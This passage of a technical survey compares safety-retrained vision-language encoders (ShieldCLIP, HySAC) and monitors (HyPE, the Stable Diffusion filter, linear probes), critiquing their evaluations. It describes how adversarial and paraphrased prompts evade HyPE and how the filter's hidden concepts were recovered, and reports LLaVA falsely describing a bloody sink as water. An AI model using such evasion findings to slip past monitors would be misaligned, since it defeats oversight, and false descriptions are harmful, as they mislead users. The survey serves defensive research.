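Changing either the data or the losses alone removed roughly two thirds of the harm that Safe-CLIP had left. Separate labels also helped, since the rate rose from 3.5% to 6.7% when the team trained ShieldCLIP on ViSUv2 but treated every generated item as unsafe.

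### Results for image generation

The closest competitor to ShieldCLIP in this test is Distorting Embedding Space (DES), a method designed for text encoders. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduces DES, which moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards calculated safe regions. The next table compares the methods on I2P prompts, using figures from Poppi and colleagues. LlavaGuard is a separate safety classifier built on a multimodal language model.

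| Text encoder | SD 1.4, NudeNet and Q16 | SD 1.4, LlavaGuard | SDXL, NudeNet and Q16 | SDXL, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1% | 24.8% | 33.6% | 33.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 11.5% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8% | 8.7% | not tested | not tested |
| DES | 3.9% | 2.1% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 1.8% | 4.6% | 1.8% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ShieldCLIP and DES are too close to rank, because their 0.4-point gap is much smaller than the likely error of the classifiers. DES did better on sexual content (1.0% against 1.8%). ShieldCLIP clearly leads on SDXL, but the comparison is uneven. SDXL has two text encoders, and for the larger one, Ahn and Jung had released only a version trained against sexual content.

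ShieldCLIP worked about as well on violence as on other kinds of harm. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the rate for violent prompts from 42.0% to 4.1%, while the weight-editing method UCE cut it to 27.8%. This suggests that training on many examples, each with its own target, can cover a concept too varied for a few directions to capture.

The advantage of SafeR-CLIP over Safe-CLIP is less certain. In its own I2P test, *SafeR-CLIP* reports nearly identical rates for the two, 16.0% and 16.1%. That test used retrained versions of both, three images per prompt instead of five, and NudeNet only for sexual content. A negative prompt, which needs no retraining, had a lower rate than either method in the same test, 12.3%.

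ShieldCLIP also did well on prompts designed to get around safeguards. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 62.5% of images generated with the original encoder and none generated with ShieldCLIP or DES. LlavaGuard flagged 1.3% for ShieldCLIP and 7.5% for DES. But these prompts came from an existing collection and were not tailored to the retrained encoder. The results for erased concepts suggest that tailored prompts would succeed more often.

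### The same classifiers as teachers and judges

NudeNet and Q16 labelled ShieldCLIP's training images and also classified the images in the main test. If Q16 misses some kind of harm, images showing it are treated as safe in training and not counted as harmful in the test. Poppi and colleagues point out that the classifiers' scores and gradients never enter the training objective. However, the labels determine which losses apply to each pair, so classifier mistakes can still affect the encoder.

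Similar overlaps occur elsewhere. The unsafe images in NSFW-Caps were selected with the same two classifiers. In ShieldCLIP's test with LLaVA, Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two judges of the generated text, and it had also written and labelled the training captions.

Results from LlavaGuard, which had no part in the training data, support the main finding. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it ranked the five encoders in the same order as the original classifiers did and measured a similar relative improvement for ShieldCLIP (93%, compared with 91%). So the improvement isn't just an effect of reusing those classifiers.

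The absolute rates are much less certain. With the original encoder, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 24.1% of images for sexual prompts, while LlavaGuard flagged 44.7%. For hateful prompts, the figures were 40.5% and 16.1% respectively. The classifiers have different standards, so a rate of 3.5% does not mean that 96.5% of the images are harmless.

#### What people preferred

Poppi and colleagues also had 20 people compare images from ShieldCLIP with images from one of three other methods, in 1,200 comparisons. A tie counted as half a vote for each method.

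| Compared with | Preferred ShieldCLIP for safety | Preferred ShieldCLIP for keeping the prompt's content |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 88.6% | 73.8% |
| SafetyDPO, which retrains the generator | 89.8% | 77.9% |

This is good evidence that ShieldCLIP's images are safer than those of the other three methods. The study did not include DES, ShieldCLIP's closest competitor, and all the prompts came from ViSUv2, which resembles the data ShieldCLIP was trained on.

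People's votes are also hard to reconcile with the classifiers' results. Since ties were split, Safe-CLIP's 11.9% of the safety vote means people saw a difference in at least 76% of comparisons. But on unsafe ViSUv2 prompts, NudeNet and Q16 had flagged only 6.1% of Safe-CLIP's images and 1.0% of ShieldCLIP's, so most comparisons should have been ties. People may have reacted to unpleasant details too mild for the classifiers to flag, or the classifiers may have missed a lot of harm. Asking people to label each image as harmful or harmless would help settle this.

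### Retrieval and image descriptions

Retraining both encoders also affects search. Poppi and colleagues also tested this, using an unsafe caption or image to search a collection of safe and unsafe items. The table shows the share of queries whose first result was harmful. The explicit photographs are real and come from NudeNet's own data.

| Encoder | ViSUv2, caption as query | ViSUv2, image as query | Explicit photographs, caption as query | Explicit photographs, image as query |
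|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2% | 95.4% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 62.9% | 71.2% | 8.2% | 28.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 21.0% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SafeR-CLIP's 70.3% is much worse than the 10.7% that its own paper reports for image queries from the same source, on which the original CLIP scored 94.1%. The two tests used different unsafe captions, so such percentages are useful for comparing encoders within one test, but not for measuring how safe a search system is in general.

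A low rate of harmful results is also not enough, because a system that returned random safe images would score perfectly. Poppi and colleagues trained a version of ShieldCLIP without the contrastive losses, and it returned no harmful images for unsafe captions. But pulling individual embeddings towards their targets had ruined the match between images and text. Every unsafe image retrieved a harmful caption, and the FID of images generated with the text encoder rose from 14.7 with the original encoder to 80.3.

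To test image descriptions, the team replaced LLaVA's image encoder without retraining the language model, then measured how often LLaVA wrote harmful text about unsafe photographs.

| Image encoder | NudeNet photographs | Other explicit photographs | Photographs of wider harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.6% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 14.6% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 17.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
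| ShieldCLIP | 12.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

All three retrained encoders greatly reduced LLaVA's harmful descriptions, by similar amounts. Safe-CLIP, the first of the three, therefore provided most of this benefit, and the later methods mainly improved retrieval and image generation.

### The cost in general ability

ShieldCLIP lost less classification accuracy than its predecessors. Across six datasets, average zero-shot accuracy was 80.2% for CLIP, 73.4% for Safe-CLIP, 77.1% for SafeR-CLIP and 78.6% for ShieldCLIP. ShieldCLIP's loss was larger on photographs of food, where accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. Retraining also seems to reduce accuracy less on these six datasets than on the 11 in the SafeR-CLIP paper, where Safe-CLIP lost 22 points and SafeR-CLIP lost 14. ShieldCLIP has no published result on those 11.

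SafeR-CLIP was better than Safe-CLIP at classification but much worse for image quality. On ordinary COCO captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID (lower is better) of 14.7 with its original encoder, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP, 17.8 with ShieldCLIP and 25.4 with SafeR-CLIP. Developers should therefore test a retrained encoder in every system that will use it.

Changing the weights of ShieldCLIP's losses shows the trade-off directly. The harmful rates are for unsafe ViSUv2 prompts.

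| Emphasis in training | Harmful images generated | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preservation | 3.3% | 15.1 |
| Published setting | 1.0% | 17.8 |
| Strong redirection | 0.7% | 19.6 |

Stronger redirection than the published setting prevented only three more harmful images per thousand and noticeably reduced quality. A search company might still choose it, because it cut the share of unsafe image queries that returned harmful text from 20.8% to 8.2%.

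Multimodal language models can also become less accurate when they use a retrained encoder. When Poppi and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.5 the Safe-CLIP image encoder, its accuracy on questions about diagrams fell from 54.8% to 50.4%, and its accuracy at saying whether an object was present fell from 87.0% to 82.8%. SafeR-CLIP reduced accuracy less in a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision. Its accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 89.1% to 87.7%, while its rate of unsafe descriptions fell from 19.6% to 9.4%.

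Poppi and colleagues describe a concern that aggressive redirection collapses the structure of the embedding space and makes it less useful in ways that standard tests don't reveal. They cite *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which shares several authors with *SafeR-CLIP*.

### Whether the encoder can still recognise harm

A more basic objection is that a model has to represent harm to recognise it. If retraining gave a violent photograph the same embedding as a peaceful one, no classifier could use the embeddings to tell them apart. A platform could not use such an encoder to moderate uploads, and a multimodal assistant that relied on it could not warn users about danger in an image.

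The published examples from LLaVA suggest that this is a practical problem. With the original encoder, LLaVA described a sink that seemed to be full of blood and inferred that someone was injured. With ShieldCLIP, it described the sink as full of water, and an explicit photograph as a woman eating a hot dog. Both descriptions are false, but the safety test counts them as successes because the text is harmless. The description of the sink could have been dangerous if the user had asked for help with an injury. A refusal would at least have shown the user that the model wasn't going to help.

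In the Safe-CLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe content from the original training data, because redirection works only if the model has already learned the concepts. They recommend retraining as a later step, before release. A platform that can run both encoders could therefore keep the original for moderation and use the retrained one for search or image generation. However, an assistant that receives images only through the retrained encoder would still misdescribe harmful ones.

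Poppi and colleagues present ShieldCLIP as one step towards safer systems and recommend continuous monitoring after deployment. That monitoring would also need a model that can recognise harm. HySAC, an alternative by some of the same researchers, keeps harmful content recognisable by giving it a separate region in the embedding space.

The objection is strongest if retraining removes all traces of harm, and the tests so far don't show that it does. The losses reward high similarity to a safe target, but two embeddings can be very similar and still differ enough for a classifier to separate them, as in the projection example after rescaling. The retrieval and image generation tests show how existing systems respond to the new embeddings, but not what a newly trained probe could extract from them. If a probe could still detect harm, a defender could use the retrained encoder for monitoring,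 but an attacker might also be able to train a small network to recover the harmful content.

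## Giving harmful content its own region in the space

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) places harmful inputs far from the centre of the space instead of moving them onto harmless ones. A system that uses HySAC, the paper's version of CLIP, can then block harmful content, show it or look for a harmless alternative. This method needs a space in which embeddings can lie at different distances from the centre, whereas CLIP places them all on a sphere, at distance one.

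### Hyperbolic space and hierarchies

HySAC uses hyperbolic space, which has far more room away from the centre than flat space. In a flat plane, a circle of radius $r$ has a circumference of $2\pi r$. In a hyperbolic plane with a curvature of −1, the circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$, which grows exponentially. At a radius of 5, the circumference is about 31 in the flat plane and 466 in the hyperbolic plane.

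Trees grow in a similar way. If every branch splits in two, the number of branches doubles at each level, and a flat plane soon runs out of room to keep them apart. *The Euclidean Space is Evil* (2022), which applies this geometry to image generation, informally describes hyperbolic space as a continuous version of a tree. General categories such as "dog" belong near the centre, and particular breeds further out.

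HySAC uses the Lorentz model of this space, which gives each point $p$ an extra coordinate $p_0$. With $\tilde p$ for the ordinary coordinates and a curvature of $-\kappa$,

$$p_0=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\kappa}+\|\tilde p\|^2}, \qquad \langle p,q\rangle_{\mathcal L} = -p_0q_0+\tilde p\cdot\tilde q, \qquad d(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\cosh^{-1}\!\left(-\kappa\langle p,q\rangle_{\mathcal L}\right)$$

The last formula gives the length of the shortest path between two points. Suppose $\kappa=1$ and two points lie 5 units from the origin in perpendicular directions. In flat space they would be 7.1 apart. In hyperbolic space, each has $p_0=\cosh 5\approx 74.2$, so $\langle p,q\rangle_{\mathcal L}\approx-5{,}507$ and the distance is 9.3, nearly as long as the 10-unit route through the origin. The midpoint of the shortest path is only 0.9 from the origin, compared with 3.5 in flat space. Similarly, the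 path between two leaves of a tree goes back through a shared branch. *The Euclidean Space is Evil* gives the example of averaging two spaniels, which produces a point closer to the centre that still represents a spaniel, but a less specific one.

HySAC places an input in this space by keeping the direction of CLIP's output vector, multiplying the vector's length by a learned factor, and converting the result into a distance from the origin.

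The hierarchy itself comes from entailment cones. Each point $q$ has a cone that opens away from the origin, and anything inside it counts as a special case of $q$. In HySAC, the angle from the cone's axis to its edge is

$$\omega(q)=\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt\kappa\,\|\tilde q\|}\right)$$

With $\kappa=1$, this angle is 30 degrees when $\|\tilde q\|=0.4$ and 14 degrees when $\|\tilde q\|=0.8$, so general concepts near the origin have wide cones that can hold many special cases. *Not All Latent Spaces Are Flat* (Briglia, Facchiano and colleagues, 2026) checked this in HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic model without safety training. At least 98% of the COCO captions about a man, a car or coffee fell inside that concept's cone, and at least 93% of captions that combined these concepts fell where the cones overlap.

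### How HySAC orders safe and unsafe content

HySAC arranges the four items in each ViSU set by distance from the origin:

$$\text{safe caption} \;\ll\; \text{safe image} \;\ll\; \text{unsafe caption} \;\ll\; \text{unsafe image}$$

Here $\ll$ means "closer to the origin than". A caption is closer to the origin than its image because it leaves out most of what the image shows. In the worked example, the words "a street" would be closest to the origin, then a photograph of the street, then the words "a street with a fight", then a picture of the fight.

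Two groups of losses produce this arrangement. The contrastive losses use negative distance as the measure of similarity (the published equation omits the minus sign, but the text describes it):

$$-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{-d(x_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d(x_i,y_k)/\tau}}$$

Poppi and colleagues apply this loss to all four pairings of safe and unsafe images with safe and unsafe captions, which keeps the four items of a set together.

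The entailment losses order the items. Let $\phi(p,q)$ be the angle at $q$ between the line that continues outwards from the origin and the line to $p$. The loss is $\max(0,\ \phi(p,q)-\omega(q))$, which is zero once $p$ is inside $q$'s cone. Training applies this loss to three pairs, to put the safe image in the safe caption's cone, the unsafe caption in the safe image's cone, and the unsafe image in the unsafe caption's cone.

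To find a harmless result for an unsafe query, HySAC moves the query straight towards the origin until it reaches a boundary based on the average distance of safe content from the origin. The query's direction stays the same, so the result should be about the same subject, but the movement also removes detail. When Poppi and colleagues moved harmless photographs towards the origin, the captions they retrieved became more general.

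### Retrieval results

The table shows how often the correct item ranked first on ViSU. In the last four rows, the collection contained both safe and unsafe items.

| Query | Correct result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | Its image, among safe images only | 36.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% |
| Unsafe caption | The matching safe image | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe image | The matching safe caption | 4.6% | 19.1% | 42.1% |
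| Unsafe caption | Its unsafe image | 68.4% | 47.7% | 81.1% |
| Unsafe image | Its unsafe caption | 67.1% | 32.1% | 80.5% |

HySAC had the best score in every row, but the comparison favours it. Poppi and colleagues moved its queries towards the safe region when the correct answer was safe and towards the unsafe region when it was unsafe. This gave HySAC information about the correct answer that CLIP and Safe-CLIP did not have. A fairer baseline would be CLIP with a filter that removes unsafe items from the results. SafeR-CLIP reached 27.9% on the second task without any shift, close to HySAC's 30.5%.

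On real photographs, HySAC's advantage over Safe-CLIP was less consistent. One set of tests used unsafe captions to search a collection of 10,000 ordinary web images and 1,000 unsafe ones. When the unsafe images came from NudeNet's data, 96.2% of HySAC's results were safe, compared with 92.6% for Safe-CLIP and 78.2% for CLIP. When the unsafe images covered a wider range of harms, such as violence and discrimination, the figure was 80.1% for HySAC and 83.4% for Safe-CLIP. With unsafe images as queries, HySAC did better than Safe-CLIP on all three sets of photographs. None of these tests measured whether the results were relevant to the query, because no dataset pairs real unsafe photographs with safe alternatives.

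HySAC lost little general ability. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of vehicles and animals, was 93.6%, compared with CLIP's 95.6%, and it was more accurate than CLIP on some other datasets.

The last two rows of the table also show a risk, since HySAC finds harmful content more reliably than CLIP does. Poppi and colleagues planned to release HySAC with code that doesn't support movement towards the unsafe region. That restriction is in the code, not the weights, so it would not stop a determined user.

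#### How much the geometry contributes

Hyperbolic space alone doesn't explain these results. When Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP in hyperbolic space, the model found the matching safe image for 5.1% of unsafe captions, fewer than ordinary Safe-CLIP did. HySAC's score fell from 30.5% to 1.4% without the loss that places unsafe captions inside the cones of safe images.

They also trained HySAC in flat space, where it scored 2.1%, and they take this as evidence that hyperbolic geometry is necessary. But the flat version may have trained badly. It kept the hyperbolic version's settings, and it did worse than the original CLIP even at matching safe captions with safe images (32.8% against 36.8%), a task on which Safe-CLIP and HySAC both improved after training on the same data. HySAC is also sensitive to its settings. Allowing cones 25% wider reduced its success with unsafe image queries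 from 42.1% to 3.6%.

The usual argument for hyperbolic space, that it grows exponentially with distance, is also weak at the distances HySAC uses. HySAC's boundary between safe and unsafe images lies about 0.53 from the origin. At the initial training curvature of −1, the circumference of a circle with that radius is only about 5% longer than in flat space. At −10, the strongest curvature that training allowed, it is at most about 50% longer.

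### Classification by distance

HySAC can also be used as a classifier that labels an image unsafe if its distance from the origin exceeds a threshold. Poppi and colleagues report 99.5% accuracy on 1,000 photographs from NudeNet and 78.9% on a mixed set of 442 images, compared with 97.3% and 76.9% for a classifier trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings. The comparison does not include Safe-CLIP.

The two HySAC scores come from different thresholds, however, as the paper's own supplementary figures show.

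| Threshold | Nudity missed, NudeNet | Harmful images missed, mixed set | False alarms, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.53 | 10.8% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.54 | 40.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

The first score matches the row for a threshold of 0.52, and the second matches the row for 0.53. No single threshold gives both. NudeNet's photographs are all explicit, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Changing the threshold by 0.01 also has a very large effect, which would make the classifier hard to calibrate for new kinds of image.

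The accuracies on the mixed set don't agree with the error rates either. The set has 237 safe and 205 unsafe images, so HySAC's error rates imply an accuracy of 88%, while those of the CLIP-based classifier (0.1% false alarms and 11.0% missed) imply 95%. If the error rates are right, the simpler CLIP-based classifier was more accurate. The safe images also contain no people, so the test doesn't measure how often HySAC would flag a photograph of swimmers or a doctor's patient.

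### Whether harmful content is a special case of harmless content

HySAC's ordering assumes that unsafe content is a more specific version of safe content. ViSU's unsafe captions generally fit this assumption because they add harm to safe captions. For example, "a street with a fight" is a special case of "a street". But the assumption fails for the badly matched ViSU pairs that *SafeR-CLIP* describes. A theft from a cash register isn't a special case of a snowboarder in mid-air, so removing detail from the theft won't produce the snowboarder.

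A threshold on distance requires a stronger assumption, because it compares content from unrelated sets. The word "murder" has to lie further from the origin than a detailed description of a wedding, even though the description is much more specific. In hyperbolic models without safety training, distance seems to represent how specific or complete the content is. *Uncertainty-guided Compositional Alignment with Part-to-Whole Semantic Representativeness in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a whole bedroom scene and its caption lying far from the origin, with the objects in the room spread over other regions. In HySAC, distance has to represent both detail and harm, so a long, unusual but harmless input could look harmful.

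The ordering also has to be trained into the model. Poppi and colleagues plotted distances in MERU, an earlier hyperbolic model, and found that it separated captions from images but not safe content from unsafe content. ViSU wrongly labels many images unsafe, and HySAC, which learned its safety ordering from those labels, pushes these images outwards too. Training HySAC on ViSUv2, which Poppi and colleagues measured as more varied and more harmful than ViSU, would show how much the ordering depends on ViSU.

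Evidence from text-only models also suggests that harmful content does not naturally lie further out. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured how far activations deviate in angle from those of 200 safe prompts. Harmful prompts formed an outer ring in one small Qwen model and an inner ring in another, so the detector had to treat deviations in either direction as suspicious. The harmful prompts were also packed much more tightly than the ordinary ones. HySAC-based detection relies on the opposite arrangement, with harmless prompts in a compact group and harmful ones outside it.

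Briglia and colleagues avoid the assumption with HyCon, which gives each concept its own direction. They embed prompts with and without a concept such as nudity, find the centre of each group, and take the shortest path from the centre of the prompts with the concept to the centre of those without it. This is the hyperbolic counterpart of a difference of class means. Because directions in a curved space depend on the starting point, HyCon carries the direction over to a new prompt's position before moving the prompt along it. A small adapter then passes the result to an ordinary image generator. Briglia and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four safety benchmarks and four generators. Unlike a general region for harm, HyCon needs a list of concepts to remove.

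### HyPE: a radius around harmless prompts

HyPE, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses HySAC's text encoder to detect harmful prompts. It is a one-class detector, which learns what normal inputs look like and flags anything else. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, adapted an older method that encloses normal data in the smallest suitable sphere. They fixed the sphere's centre at the origin, which leaves only the radius $R$ to learn. If $d_i$ is the distance of harmless prompt $i$ from the origin, training minimises

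$$\frac{1}{2}R^2+\frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ d_i-R)$$

The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises harmless prompts left outside. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best radius leaves a share $\nu R$ of the harmless prompts outside, so the learned radius is in effect a percentile of their distances. Maljkovic and colleagues chose $\nu=0.0325$, so if $R$ is near 0.5, HyPE should wrongly flag about 1.6% of its training prompts.

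This last step is the only one that uses no harmful data. HySAC's encoder had already learned from ViSU's unsafe captions and images, and the team chose $\nu$ by testing HyPE on both harmful and harmless ViSU prompts. HyPE could therefore miss kinds of harm that the encoder never learned to push outwards.

Its results were best on data similar to ViSU. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

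| Test prompts | Measure | HyPE | Best of five other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | F1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA | F1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | F1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| I2P, 340 sexual or violent prompts | Accuracy | 66% | 65% |
| NSFW56k, captions of explicit images | Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| COCO, harmless captions | Accuracy | 99% | 99% |

On SneakyPrompt and I2P, HyPE performed as well as an existing text classifier, but the classifier wrongly flagged 39% of COCO captions, compared with 1% for HyPE.

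HyPE raised many more false alarms on unfamiliar prompts. On SneakyPrompt, its recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.68. The test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which implies that HyPE flagged about 44% of the harmless ones. Some of those were suggestive, such as one about a dancing woman in lingerie, and people might disagree about the labels. Disputed labels don't explain the false alarms on Spanish, French and Italian translations of ViSU. HyPE detected 84% to 90% of the harmful prompts in these translations, but its precision implies that it also flagged roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless ones. A one-class detector flags inputs that differ from those it was fitted on, and HyPE was fitted on English prompts.

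Maljkovic and colleagues also fitted a one-class detector to ordinary CLIP embeddings and report a precision of 0.08, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.66. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.15, however. A precision of 0.50 would be consistent with the reported F1 and the balanced test data, but would mean that the detector flagged almost everything. This is a very weak baseline. A probe trained on CLIP embeddings of both harmful and harmless prompts would better test whether hyperbolic space helps.

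The share of a prompt's five nearest neighbours that have the same safe or unsafe label also helps show whether retraining removes all traces of harm. This share averaged 91% in HySAC, 78% in CLIP and 60% in Safe-CLIP. Random mixing of equal groups would give about 50%, so Safe-CLIP has largely mixed safe and unsafe prompts, though a trained probe might still separate them.

### HyPS: replacing the words responsible

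HyPS tries to repair the prompts that HyPE flags. It gradually changes the word vectors from a neutral starting point to their actual values and adds up how strongly HyPE's output responds to each vector. The words with the highest totals are the likely cause of the flag. HyPS can then delete these words, replace them with antonyms from a thesaurus and delete any that have none, or use the thesaurus and have a language model write the missing replacements.

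After these edits, HyPE no longer flagged 85% of the prompts edited by deletion and 65% of those edited by the language model. This isn't an independent test of harm, because HyPE both selected the words to change and classified the edited prompts. Edited prompts can also lose their meaning. In one published example, a man on a tennis court has a gun and shoots at other players. After editing, he has "a green" and nose-dives at them.

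In a more independent test, Maljkovic and colleagues used 3,702 unsafe captions from *UnsafeBench* to search for images with CLIP. The top result was never safe with the original captions, but it was safe for about 49% of the edited ones, whichever editing method was used. The matching unsafe image ranked first about 7% of the time after editing, down from 39%. The edits therefore usually broke the link between a caption and its original image, but about half of the searches still returned an unsafe image, which is no better than choosing at random if half the collection was safe.

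### The adaptive test

Maljkovic and colleagues also tested HyPE against an adversary with full access to the encoder and the radius. They used 1,000 ViSU prompts and increased the pressure to evade detection. HyPE's recall fell from 0.99 with no pressure to 0.80 at a pressure of 0.3, 0.35 at 0.5 and 0.12 at the maximum of 1.

They reply that prompts can evade HyPE only by giving up their harmful intent, so a missed prompt does little damage. As evidence, they show several versions of one prompt and a selection of generated images. These examples fit the claim, since the prompt printed for the highest pressure setting no longer mentions the nudity and blood in the original. But even the version made without any pressure is mostly a string of word fragments, and it is hard to tell from such text what an image generator would draw.

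The paper gives no harm score for the 1,000 prompts or their images, although the same team used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in another experiment. This omission matters most at the middle settings. At 0.5, about 650 prompts evaded HyPE, and if only 5% of them still produced harmful images, an adversary would have more than 30 working prompts. The search also ran for only ten rounds, and a longer one might find prompts that keep more of the original intent.

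A second test in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the reply. An automatic paraphraser reworded prompts and used HyPE's decisions to choose among the versions. HyPE's recall on ViSU fell from 0.98 to 0.67, and to 0.58 with heavier rewording. Maljkovic and colleagues say this paraphrasing preserves the prompts' meaning. If it does, HyPE missed at least a third of the harmful prompts even though their intent had not changed. HyPE still did better than the four other detectors in this test, three of which caught none of the reworded ViSU prompts.

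To support their reply, the team would need to generate images from every prompt that evades HyPE in both tests and have people or an independent classifier count the harmful ones.

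## Monitoring with similarity thresholds and linear probes

A monitor leaves the model and its vectors unchanged. It computes a score from an input's position and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The operator then decides whether to block it, warn the user or run a second check. Early monitors measured an input's similarity to stored concepts in CLIP's embedding space, while many newer ones use the activations of the language model that answers the user.

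### Similarity to stored concepts

The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it does. CLIP's image encoder turns each generated picture into an embedding $x$. The checker compares $x$ with 17 stored text embeddings $c_k$, each with its own threshold $t_k$, and blacks out the picture if

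$$\cos(x, c_k) > t_k \quad \text{for any } k$$

This blocks 17 caps on the sphere. Three other stored concepts describe children, and if a picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds.

The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues embedded candidate words and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, with close matches for the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity, so the checker does not test for violence or gore. It blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts, probably because of how people caption them on the web.

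Q16, from *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), replaces hand-picked words with learned vectors. The name refers to a question about offensive content in a standard form for documenting datasets. Q16 keeps CLIP frozen and tunes two text embeddings, $t_1$ for inappropriate images and $t_0$ for all others, on up to 1,506 labelled images. CLIP's usual rule for choosing between two captions then gives

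$$P(\text{inappropriate} \mid x) = \frac{e^{x\cdot t_1/\tau}}{e^{x\cdot t_0/\tau}+e^{x\cdot t_1/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x\cdot(t_1-t_0)/\tau}}$$

This is logistic regression with weights $(t_1-t_0)/\tau$ and no offset, so Q16 is in effect a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings.

Both methods are now dated as safeguards, although researchers still use Q16 to label and measure harmful images, as in ShieldCLIP. *DiffGuard* (December 2024) still described the Stable Diffusion checker as the only open-source one made for image generators like it, and proposed classifying the text prompt instead of the image. Newer systems often use guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful content. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers text, images, video and audio, and writes out its reasoning. *OmniGuard* (2025) introduces a similar reasoning model, unrelated to the probe of the same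 name described below.

A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed, while a guard model adds a lot because it processes every input again.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. The share of alarms that are true is

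$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 8.7\%$$

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, the same monitor would be 97% accurate, and 99% of its alarms would be correct. Published accuracies are therefore poor predictors of how a monitor will perform on ordinary traffic.

Catching every harmful input would raise the share of true alarms only to 9.1%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 1.5% for a monitor that follows a model's activations as it generates text. At a rate of 1.5% and the same recall, only about 6% of alarms would be true.

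The same arithmetic applies when developers filter web images before training. LAION has a CLIP-based detector for explicit images, and its repository lists the concepts behind the Stable Diffusion checker in plain words. Rando and colleagues argue that selecting training data carefully is probably much more effective than filtering a generator's output. But a filter limited to those concepts would leave violent images in the dataset. Even a filter that covered every kind of harm would, at the error rates above, leave 50,000 harmful images in a collection of a billion and remove about 10 million harmless ones. An audit based on the same embeddings would probably miss many of those 50,000 too.

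Checking each alarm with a second classifier can remove most of the false ones. If the second classifier keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 10 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors, which is unlikely if they were trained on the same data in the same way.

### One direction per domain in text-only models

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on eight small text-only models in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. For each layer, they computed the direction that LEACE uses to measure a concept. They chose the layer where this direction best separated 100 validation prompts, then trained a linear classifier at that layer on 500 prompts.

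The table compares F1 scores for their probes on Llama 3.2 3B with the best of the guard models tested on each task.

| Test | Probe | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Law | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Social media messages | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Attempts to override a model's instructions | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because each one had trained on examples from the dataset used to test it, and the guard models had not. With 200 training prompts per language, the same model's scores in 16 languages other than English ranged from 0.75 for Arabic to 0.84 for German. Ermellino and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of guard models.

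Each domain and language had its own probe, so the "single direction" in the title is one per setting, and the results don't show a direction shared by all settings. Some of the directions may mainly reflect vocabulary, a problem that also affects other harm probes. In BERT, an older text encoder, the AUROC for education prompts was already 0.97 at the input layer, before the network had combined any words, and no later layer did better. For implicit hate speech, which has fewer telltale words, the AUROC rose from 0.73 at the input layer to 0.79.

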